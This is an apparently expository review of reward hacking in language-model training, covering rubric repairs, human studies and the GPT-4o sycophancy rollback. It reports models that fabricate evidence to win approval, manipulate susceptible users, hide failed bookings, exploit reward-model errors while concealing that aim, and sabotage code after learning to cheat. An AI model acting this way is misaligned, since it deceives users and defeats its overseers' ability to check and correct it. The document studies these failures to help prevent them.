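Developers can look for a rubric's gaps before training begins. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one language model writes a response that meets every criterion but contains a serious fault, such as correctly naming Paris as the capital of France and then placing it in Asia. If a separate judge confirms the fault, another model revises the rubric so that the response no longer passes. The cycle runs up to seven times.

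Accuracy at picking the better of two responses rose from 70.1% with the original rubrics to 77.1% with the repaired ones. Most of this gain depended on having the attacking model write a bad response, because accuracy reached only 71.7% when it described possible faults without producing a response that had them. The repaired rubrics were only slightly longer, averaging 4.66 criteria compared with 4.36 on one benchmark, so the gain came more from better criteria than from extra ones.

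Another approach, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), leaves the rubric itself unchanged but omits a random 30% to 50% of its criteria at each training step. All the responses in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one generic criterion, such as opening every answer with a summary, then earns reward only some of the time, while an answer that is better in many ways keeps its advantage.

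Rubrics often contain overlapping criteria, which weakens this method. If two criteria reward the same habit and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. Removing similar criteria together raises that to 50%, and it improved the results further in both medicine and science. At a 60% removal rate, however, the medical policy did slightly worse than with the full rubric, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

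Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, change the reward so that it also takes account of text that no criterion asked for. A grader splits the response into sentences and decides whether each is factually correct and whether it contributes to meeting the rubric. Precision is the share of sentences that pass both tests. Recall is the ordinary rubric score. The reward is

reward = (1 + b²) × precision × recall / (b² × precision + recall)

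where b sets how much recall counts relative to precision. With b at 1, a response can't score well unless both are high.

Suppose a response meets the whole rubric in ten sentences, one of which is the false claim about alcohol. Recall is 1.0 and precision is 0.9, so the reward is about 0.95, compared with 1.0 under the ordinary rubric reward. If the policy adds ten sentences of padding, precision falls to 0.45 and the reward to about 0.62. The padding therefore lowers the reward much more than the single error does. The formula also weights all errors equally, so the claim about alcohol lowers the reward no more than a wrong date would.

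The three repairs were tested on different measures, all with language models as judges. "Before" in this table means training on unrepaired rubrics with the ordinary reward.

| Repair | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing rubrics first | Length-adjusted chat win rate, 3-billion policy | 18.2% | 24.3% |
| Repairing rubrics first | The same, for a stronger 4-billion policy | 41.7% | 42.4% |
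| Dropping half the criteria | Stronger judge's score late in training, medicine | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Dropping half the criteria | The same, for science | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Penalising imprecision | Wins against the untrained model, medicine | 3.1% | 68.0% |

*Rubric Armor* produced the best policy in 13 of 15 comparisons, but the gains were small for the strongest policy. The paper correctly describes its evidence about reward hacking as indirect, because it compared finished policies and did not track whether the true reward fell as the training reward rose. The repair can only close gaps that the attacking model finds, and a policy in training tries far more than seven responses.

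Randomly removing rubric criteria slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria removed. The peaks were similar, so a developer who stopped at the right moment would lose little by keeping the full rubric. Knowing when to stop is difficult because the stronger judge costs about 20 times as much as the one used in training. The researchers ran each condition only once, and in one of the smaller medical experiments removing half the criteria made no difference. The method also can't compensate for a criterion that was never in the rubric.

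Penalising imprecision produced the largest change. The average answer shrank from about 9,200 characters to 3,500, while the rubric score fell only from 35.7 to 32.5. Adding two criteria to every rubric, one requiring factual correctness and the other requiring every part to be necessary, raised the win rate only from 3.1% to 4.3%. That fits the argument about summing criteria, since a policy can make up for points lost on correctness by covering more facts. Multiplying precision by recall mostly prevents this.

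Ryu and colleagues trained another policy by having the grader judge whether its response or the untrained model's was better overall. This policy beat the untrained model 65.4% of the time, almost as often as the policy trained with the more elaborate reward, but it met less of the rubric (27.5). Much of the benefit of the more elaborate reward may therefore come from judging the whole response, with the rubric mainly helping to preserve coverage. However, the grader was told to consider coverage, necessity and correctness, so even the simpler comparison relied on some explicit criteria.

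### How well the model judges match experts

Almost every number here depends on language models judging other language models. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their judges against medical and science experts, who had marked whether responses met about 3,200 criteria in each subject. They measured agreement with macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising passes and failures. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. In the two subjects, the strong verifier scored 80.1 and 80.2, and the weak verifier 76.3 and 74.5.

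The strong verifier thus matched the experts about as well as the panel did. Some of the credits the panel rejected in the strong verifier's runs may have been correct, and the 15–28% error rates may partly reflect disagreement between equally good judges. The rise under the weak verifier is harder to dismiss, because the HealthBench scores also fell. But the experts had marked answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which were not trained against these verifiers. No one checked whether the panel still agrees with experts on responses optimised to look as if they meet the criteria.

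The preference for the untrained model also depends on how the judges' instructions are worded. Mahmoud and colleagues told the judges to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter answer without any. Ryu and colleagues used the same instructions for their main results, then repeated part of the test with different ones. Against the untrained model, the win rate of one experimental policy rose from 14.3% to 65.2%, and that of another from 20.7% to 88.6%. They didn't retest the policy trained on the ordinary rubric reward, so its 3.1% win rate might also have been quite different. These studies used models to compare the trained and untrained answers. Physicians comparing them blind could establish how bad the decline in medicine is.

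## Experiments that train models to win approval

The studies of rubrics relied on language models to judge whether a policy had improved or only looked better. In 2024, Wen and colleagues instead had people spend about 150 hours judging work that models produced before and after training, using tasks with known answers.

### Whether people approve more wrong answers

The study used a reading task and a programming task. In the reading task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage, typically around 5,000 tokens long, and argued for its choice. Groups of three to five readers with no time limit had established the correct answer, and the alternative was the wrong answer with the most votes. In the programming task, the policy wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's unit tests (34 on average).

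The team trained each 7-billion-parameter policy against an automatic score. For the reading task, they tried two reward models. One was a task-specific model trained on human verdicts on answers and arguments that Khan and colleagues had collected for their debate experiments. The other was a general model trained on about 39,000 votes from Chatbot Arena.

There weren't enough human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so the team watched evaluators work and found that they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. It therefore rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest unit tests. This crude score correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between different evaluators' verdicts (0.63). A program's actual correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

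To judge the results, Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python. They had already dismissed candidates who were careless or who agreed with whatever the policy said. Readers could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Programmers had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither group knew whether a response came from the trained policy or the starting one.

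| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong responses approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The last column covers only the items that the policy got wrong both before and after training. Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. After the policy was trained with the task-specific reward model, readers judged its answers less accurately than chance. They also approved more wrong answers with complete confidence.

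The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the training reward, so a few gullible evaluators can't account for the increase. Evaluators didn't put in less effort either. Readers used their full three minutes for both policies, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

Both versions of the reading policy invented evidence. The starting policy's evidence was often irrelevant, and it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained policy argued more consistently. On a question about open-access publishing, it made up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason for agreeing.

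The trained programming policy wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions. Evaluators found this code hard to follow, so they relied on their own tests. The trained policy's wrong programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, while the starting policy's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one case, the trained policy's program passed 26.8% of the problem's full test set and the starting policy's passed 58.3%, but the evaluator caught only the starting policy's error.

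The researchers also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. A similar detector had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger. In this experiment, the detector did little better than guessing. Methods that work on deliberately built examples may therefore fail on behaviour that training produces by accident.

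### Training on the true reward

In an appendix, Wen and colleagues report an experiment that replaced the training reward with the true one. The reading policy earned reward only for choosing the correct answer, and the programming policy only for passing every unit test. Evaluators judged the results on 160 of the original 250 questions per task. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the share of wrong responses that people approved increased far less than under the original reward. The evaluators of programs also became better at knowing when to be confident.

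With this reward, a wrong answer cannot score higher than a right one, so the incentive that Cotra predicted is absent. The result supports the view that the policies had learned to mislead because the rewards were imperfect, not because of reinforcement learning itself.

The run trained on the true reward is much weaker evidence about whether better human feedback would have the same effect. The true reward was available only because other people had already spent unlimited time on the passages or written thorough tests. Developers turn to human feedback when they have no such answers or tests. Better evaluators would still make some mistakes, and a run with no errors can't show how much a policy would mislead people at a given error rate, which is the practical question.

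The true reward also did not depend on the reading policy's arguments. These were generally unconvincing, and many evaluators marked themselves as unsure. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from not training the policy to persuade. A developer who wants the policy to explain its answers would have to reward good explanations, which someone would have to judge.

### What the reward models could not see

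Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, originally meant to build on this experiment. When they re-ran the published code for the reading task with the general reward model, training reward again rose and accuracy again fell slightly. But they noticed that each trained policy gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting policy supplied with the code already answered B 88.5% of the time.

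The code turned out to cut each passage off after a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that in 88.6% of the training examples they no longer contained enough information to settle the question. Both reward models received only the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, without the passage. The policy usually couldn't determine which answer was right, and the reward model couldn't check, so about the best the policy could do was pick an answer and argue well for it.

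They then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. This required a newer policy, Llama 3.1, because the older Llama 2 couldn't take in such long texts. They also had the policy reason before it answered, and they rewrote the reward model's instructions to resemble those in the debate experiments. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original policy had stayed at around 50%. (An appendix gives 36% to 70%, so the starting figure is uncertain.)

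This is a serious problem for the original result, but the new experiment covered only one of the three settings and included no human evaluators. The repaired policy still got 28% of the questions wrong, and nobody has tested whether people find those wrong answers more convincing than the starting policy's.

Missing text also can't fully explain the original fall in accuracy, although the critique's summary attributes the hacking entirely to missing information. In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer policy and the new instructions but brought back the shortened passages and the reward model that saw no passage. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the training reward rose, so the run didn't meet their definition of reward hacking. They didn't test the newer policy and the new instructions separately, partly because each run with full passages occupied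 eight expensive processors for about three days.

Their definition is also narrow. The training reward apparently rose in this run while accuracy hardly moved, which would still count as reward hacking in the usual sense. Wen and colleagues had reported a similar result, with higher approval but flat correctness. Only human evaluators could establish whether the arguments in this run had become more persuasive.

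The comparison between the two new runs is more informative. With the same model and instructions, the policy learned to answer correctly when the passage was available and not when it was missing. A reward model that can see the passage gives better feedback, but the policy also received the passage, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of better feedback from the benefit of giving the policy more information.

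In the original experiments, correctness rose when Wen and colleagues trained on the true reward, which complicates the critique a little. If the true-reward run on the reading task used the same shortened passages, the policy must have found some clues in the questions and answer options, and missing text wasn't the only thing limiting its correctness in the other runs.

The programming result is more reliable. The experiment's code cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The main built-in influence was the reward itself, because a policy that needs to pass only the two easiest tests earns no extra reward for handling hard cases. The researchers had chosen this reward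 to imitate how their evaluators worked.

In a reply included in the forum version of the critique, the original team says that the flaws in the reward models were intended, because the experiment was meant to simulate flawed supervision. They still call the deception unintended because they never prompted the policies to deceive people, trained them on examples of deception or rewarded it explicitly. They also say that popular training software often shortens long texts, and that many companies can't afford to train on full-length ones. They didn't give the task-specific reward model the passage because real evaluators don't have time to check a long article for every answer.

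That last comparison is limited because the evaluators in their own study had the passage and three minutes to look through it, while the reward model had nothing to check an argument against. The judges in the debate experiments hadn't read the passage either, but they could rely on verified quotations. Chandna and colleagues also object that the paper never mentioned the missing passage, although it claimed to study standard practice. A table in the original paper's appendix does list the reward model's inputs, without the passage, but few readers would have noticed.

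The human study's result still stands. People with the passage in front of them approved about two thirds of the trained policies' wrong answers, up from less than half. But the critique casts doubt on how often ordinary RLHF, where the policy can find the right answer and the reward model can recognise it, would produce policies like these.

### Users who reward bad advice

Chandna and colleagues accept that the incentive exists and has already caused misleading behaviour in products trained on user ratings. This type of training also contributed to the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Unlike paid evaluators, users rate answers to their own questions, and the model may have a lot of information about each user. Carroll had earlier helped to study this type of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll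 and colleagues, 2025).

The team started from Llama 3 8B, an open model with safety training, and had it talk to simulated users in four settings. In each round, a language model predicted how the users would rate the conversations. The team then trained Llama to imitate the conversations with the highest predicted ratings and avoid those with the lowest, and used the updated model in the next round.

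| Setting | What pleased the simulated user | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking | News of a successful booking | To hide failed bookings or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | A good experience after choosing something harmful | To play down the risks |
| Politics | Agreement with the user's opinion | To agree, however extreme the opinion |

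The trained policy told a chef who had survived a heroin overdose that a small dose would help with a food critic's visit. It also reassured a transplant patient that skipping a dose of an anti-rejection drug wouldn't matter much. The starting model had behaved well except in some cases in the advice setting. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme.

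The team wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward bad advice, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would do so. But the team did not tell the policy to deceive or manipulate anyone. The booking setting also doesn't depend on unusual users, because anyone who can't see the error message will be pleased to hear that the booking went through. This is much like the hidden installation error in Lang and colleagues' proof.

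Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward harmful replies. The policy's input included notes from earlier conversations, which described those users as gullible and the others as, for example, independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the policy learned to treat the two groups differently. The team tested it on two versions of a man who had shouted at his colleague and his wife, changing only the notes. The reply to the independent version praised him for facing up to his anger and offered to help him explore its causes. The reply to the gullible version said that his staff and family were to blame and that he should assert his dominance.

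In follow-up experiments, half the users were susceptible and the clues were harder to read. The policy could still learn to tell susceptible users from the others by an arbitrary trait, by slight differences in their first message, or by what they said in their second, though some of these cases were slightly harder for it.

This result bears on the dispute over whether rare opportunities to game feedback matter. In theory, the incentive to exploit a prompt doesn't depend on how common the prompt is, and in this experiment the policy learned to exploit susceptible users even when they made up only 2% of users. But those users were clearly labelled, and the policy could learn the behavior in small steps, starting from a reply that was only a little too encouraging.

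The behaviour is also hard to notice when few users are susceptible. If 2% of users are susceptible, a developer who reads 30 randomly chosen conversations has about a 55% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Williams and colleagues ran their policies through two standard tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language. Policies trained with only susceptible users often scored about the same as the starting model, and the policy trained with 2% susceptible users showed no difference from it.

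### Remedies that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data, including preference pairs from HH-RLHF, into the training data. Even when the safety data made up as much as 75% of the total, it only slightly reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. It did improve the policy's benchmark scores, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the policy had become safer.

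A stronger language model also reviewed the conversations and removed harmful ones before the policy could learn from them. Four versions of this filter were tested. One used a general instruction to look for harm, one used a written list of principles, one removed any conversation that scored above 2 out of 5 for harm, and one turned rejected conversations into examples to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was consistently the best, and combining their advantages didn't reliably bring further gains.

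In the booking setting, filtering stopped the policy from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the policy learned to discourage people from booking instead. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival but was worried about reading subtitles. After the booking system failed, the filtered policy didn't mention the failure. It agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. The user would have discovered a false confirmation on arriving at the festival, but might never suspect this advice.

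The filter failed for different reasons in different settings. In the booking and advice settings, the reviewing model often didn't recognise the subtler manipulation. In the therapy and politics settings, it could recognise most of the harmful conversations, and the team confirmed that the filter removed them. The policy still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter accepted. These contained milder forms of the behaviour that pleased susceptible users, and the policy learned to take it further.

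A better reviewer might close the gap in the booking setting, for example one that also saw the error message and checked whether the policy told the user about it. But the therapy result suggests that removing bad examples isn't enough if the remaining ratings still favour the same tendency. Developers would need to correct those ratings or stop training on them.

The researchers also gave the policies a private space to reason before replying. They found some signs of deliberate manipulation, but more often the reasoning seemed distorted to justify whatever training had rewarded. In the therapy setting, that would mean arguing that encouragement was good for the user. This differs somewhat from Cotra's training game, which a model plays knowingly. A policy that rationalizes bad advice could do just as much harm, and a developer reading its reasoning would find fewer warning signs.

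Paid evaluators are harder to target. A policy usually has no information about the person who will judge its response, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many evaluators share. The exception is when evaluators hold the conversations themselves and reveal something about who they are. Williams and colleagues had no data from real users, and cited Wen and colleagues' human study as evidence that real people can be fooled in a similar way. The later critique weakens the half of that evidence that comes from the reading task.

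### From trained errors to new ones

A policy that deceives gullible users may have learned habits specific to certain situations, or something more general. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour consistently spread to new topics within a setting and often to other settings. To test how far such learning generalises, researchers need opportunities that the policy knows about but has never been rewarded for taking.

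In work at Anthropic for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues made up 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, so that a model could learn to exploit them. The invented errors included preferring recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong there, and penalising responses that recommend seeing a doctor. The team had a language model write research abstracts, company memos, food blogs and other documents that discussed these errors as established facts, then trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on them. This training taught the model about the errors, but it hadn't yet started to exploit them.

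The team then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, first by having it imitate responses that did so and then by reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that actually made those errors. The researchers removed any imitation examples in which the other five errors could have come up, and the simulated reward model neither rewarded nor penalized exploiting those five.

After training, the model also exploited the five held-out errors much more often than before. For each error, the team measured

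exploitation rate = responses that exploit the error / responses where the error could apply

so a recipe without chocolate counted against the rate, but a poem didn't. Two other ways of dividing the errors into 47 and five gave similar results.

The team also tested the model on reward-model errors that did not appear in its training. They showed it several news articles, one of which reported that reward models give higher scores to answers containing blocks of computer code, even when the blocks serve no purpose. They then asked about a different article, on solar panels, and the trained model put part of its answer in a code block. To check that the model wasn't simply adopting any preference it read about, the researchers repeated the test with articles that attributed such preferences to other groups, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers, and subtracted the average effect of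 those articles from the original effect. The difference was near zero before the model was trained to exploit errors and rose during that training.

No training had rewarded useless code blocks, so a fixed set of habits can't explain this result. The model had learned to do what it believed reward models score highly. This is close to testing whether a model adapts when told that its evaluators have new blind spots, and here the model did adapt.

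The model adapted in conditions that the researchers had designed to make this likely. They stated the knowledge plainly, gave all the errors a common label and consistently rewarded 47 of them. When they skipped the documents, the model showed much less of the behaviour, so the spread to new errors depended on what it had read. When they skipped the imitation stage, it still learned the general behaviour, although imitation made exploitation easier to discover during reinforcement learning. Real models also read about the flaws of reward models in published research, but that information is scattered and less consistent. The experiment shows that training can turn knowledge of errors into a general aim of exploiting them, but not how often ordinary training would do so.

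The researchers also taught the model to hide this aim. One of the 52 errors was that reward models supposedly gave very low scores to responses that admitted being influenced by such errors. The researchers also trained the model on hostile questions designed to make it confess. Anthropic then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to its training data found the cause. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed after more than 70 hours of combined work.

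The held-out errors are the most troubling part for developers who want to improve feedback. The simulated reward model did not favour those five behaviours, so a check of its scores on them would have found nothing wrong. The trained model learned them because other parts of the feedback were faulty. But the feedback didn't penalise them either, and the experiment doesn't show whether accurate feedback on those five behaviours would have prevented them.

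*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the work on Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. It used the same documents but replaced reinforcement learning with direct training on pairs of responses, one exploiting many errors and the other few. The model again exploited held-out errors, but a model trained only to imitate the high-scoring responses did not. Comparing good and bad responses may have made it clearer what the examples had in common, though the experiment didn't test this explanation.

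### From cheating on tests to sabotage

In these experiments, the behaviour that spread was still a way of pleasing the source of the reward. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, tested whether learning to cheat can also make a model misbehave in ways that earn no reward. The researchers took a model that had received only its initial training on text and told it, through synthetic documents or prompts, how to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, which they selected because those ways of cheating would work.

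The model learned to cheat, as the researchers had expected. In separate tests, it also began to cooperate with people with malicious aims, pretend to share its developers' goals, and sabotage code when working as a programming agent, including some of the study's own code. The researchers had given the model knowledge of how to cheat and tasks that rewarded cheating, but they had not trained it to do any of these other things.

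After ordinary RLHF on chat conversations, the model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the cheating. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks also helped, even though the faulty reward was left unchanged. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. A likely explanation is that cheating teaches a model something about what sort of model it is only if the cheating goes against instructions.

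The rewards in this study came from automatic tests, so the study doesn't show that learning to flatter or mislead human evaluators has the same effect. Williams and colleagues' policies, which learned to mislead people, often scored no worse than the starting model on general tests of sycophancy and toxic language. But the policies had no opportunity for sabotage in those tests, and Anthropic's model also looked well behaved in ordinary chat after RLHF. To settle the question, researchers would have to train a policy on flawed human approval and then give it the same agentic tests.

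## Reward hacking in deployed systems

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become noticeably sycophantic: it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had not intended this, whereas the researchers in the earlier experiments had instructed their simulated users to reward bad advice. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

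### What changed in GPT-4o

OpenAI published two explanations in 2025, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on April 29 and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on May 2. According to the May post, OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several weighted reward signals, which cover such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

The April update combined several changes, including ones that made better use of user feedback, newer data and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

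Changing the weights can do this even if no signal becomes less accurate. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.3 above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering reply 0.5 higher. The candid reply leads by 0.22 if user ratings make up 10% of the total, but the flattering reply leads by 0.02 if they make up 40%. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy's odds of flattering are about 11 times higher in the second case. These numbers are invented because OpenAI's posts don't give the real weights.

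The May post is less confident about the cause than the April post. In April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In May, its "early assessment" was that each change may have played a part and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

OpenAI knows from its own records which signals it added, what its tests found and when it released the model, but it inferred the cause. To establish the cause, the company would have had to train the same update without the thumbs signal and compare the two models, and neither post reports such a comparison. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, so the problem may have come from combining them. The simulated experiments make the thumbs signal a more plausible cause, but outsiders must rely on the company's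 account of how much it contributed.

### Why testing did not stop the release

OpenAI tested the update in three main ways. Its automated tests covered mathematics, programming, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, choices between answers and use of the product with those of other users. Those given the new model seemed to like it. Finally, experienced staff talked to the model at length. Some said that its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

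The A/B test could hardly have led to any other result, because it counted thumbs-up ratings, which the model had been rewarded for in training. Ziegler and colleagues had recognised the same problem in 2019. A larger test would have measured users' approval more precisely, but it would not have shown whether they were approving of the right things.

Small trials are also bad at detecting rare but serious harm. Suppose an update seriously misleads one user in 10,000 each week. A week-long trial with 5,000 users would have about a 61% chance of including no such case, but a full release to 500 million users would harm about 50,000 people a week.

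By Sunday, April 27, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and it says this reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early.

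The April post also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Users usually click thumbs-up or thumbs-down before they have acted on an answer. If they rated it a few weeks later, they could consider whether the advice had worked. Delayed ratings would help less with manipulation that the user never discovers.

Neither post reports how often the updated model was sycophantic, how that compared with the previous version, or how many people it harmed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode responded to a New York Times article by Kashmir Hill about people whose conversations with a chatbot "sent them spiraling". Such reports show how serious the harm to an individual can be. They can't show how much of it the update caused, because nobody recorded the experiences of a comparable group that kept using the older model. The public knows about this case because users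 noticed the change within days. A model that became more flattering over a year might not have prompted a withdrawal or an explanation.

### Public votes as a source of reward

Developers also compete for approval in public. Chatbot Arena, which later became LMArena and is now called Arena, lets anyone enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. The site converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry formula, which here compares whole models instead of single responses. On its chess-like scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time. A win against a strong model counts for more than a win against a weak one.

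A developer who submits many versions of a model for public rating and releases the one rated highest is using best-of-n selection, with the public in place of the reward model, even though the ratings aren't a training reward in themselves. A high rating brings enough publicity to make this worth doing.

In April 2025, Meta released the model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a rating of 1417 on the site, which put it in second place. Meta's announcement said that an "experimental chat version" had earned the rating, but the organisers complained that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised "to optimize for human preference" (Willison, 2025). When the organisers added the downloadable version, it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. A social media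 post in that report put it in 32nd place.

The two rankings show that Meta's customisation pleased voters, but not that it made the answers less accurate, and some people may want a friendlier chatbot. Meta's clearest fault was using one model's popularity to promote another.

### What voters reward

The organisers had already tried to separate style from substance. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that started the site, added style to the formula:

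P(A wins) = logistic(strength of A − strength of B + c × style difference)

The fit estimates the strengths and c together, so a model no longer gets credit for wins that its style explains. For length, the style difference starts from the difference between the two answers' token counts, divided by their sum. A 20-token gap therefore counts much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (0.02).

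Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, about eight times that of the next feature, the number of lists. Without length in the formula, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because long answers contain more lists. After the correction, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

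Arena later extended the correction to emoji and emotional tone, using a language model to classify the tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, the rate a 100-point rating lead would predict, though this comparison doesn't control for which models wrote the answers. Neutral answers lost to answers in every other tone except mildly negative. The experimental Llama 4 dropped in rank after the extended correction, and The Decoder, a news site, reports that the earlier style correction moved it from second place to fifth.

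These corrections are estimated from existing votes rather than from an experiment that varied style and kept the content the same. LMSYS acknowledged that an answer might be long because it explains its reasoning, in which case the correction removes some credit for real quality. The correction can also leave undeserved credit in place, because a confident false claim adds no length, bold text or emoji, and voters who believe it still raise the model's corrected rating.

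The correction also leaves the votes themselves unchanged, so training directly on them teaches a model the voters' taste in style. A small number of such votes may be enough, since *From Lists to Emojis* found that biased examples making up less than 1% of the training data could give a reward model a significant bias towards particular formats. The problem is not specific to one site. A rival ranking from 2025, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, adjusts for length, formatting and how long an answer takes to load.

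### Testing in private and choosing the winner

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 experimental versions that Meta tested anonymously on the main site in the run-up to Llama 4's release. Google tested ten between January and March. Developers could withdraw the versions that did badly without publishing their scores. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site.

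A rating based on a limited number of votes depends partly on luck, so the highest of several ratings will on average be too high. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names and got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. When they entered two different versions of a larger model, the ratings were 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Arena's organisers replied that the identical models' margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can choose the higher rating benefits from this noise. With such margins, the luckiest of 27 identical models would on average be rated about 20 points too high, enough to raise its expected share of wins from 50% to about 53%.

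The two sides disagreed about how much private testing helps. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but their paper gives it as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. The organisers pointed out that the result depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. The organisers estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, shrinking to nothing as new votes come in. They also said that their testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer.

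Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allow developers to test several versions of a model. If a developer tested a model before releasing it, the site marks its rating as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer who wants a rating published before release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model, which addresses what Meta did.

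New votes correct for luck, because a lucky model is unlikely to be lucky again, but not for a preference that voters share. If one of 27 versions wins because it is warmer or wordier, it will keep winning, and its rating will settle at a level that reflects those qualities. The organisers maintain that any substantial gain must come from real improvement in the model and that helping developers find their best version is good. This follows only if the qualities voters prefer make a model better. Willison objected that the arrangement gives developers a strong incentive to game the ratings, whatever the size of the statistical advantage.

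Singh and colleagues also tested what developers could gain from the prompts and votes they receive through the site. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from the arena.

| Share of training data from the arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

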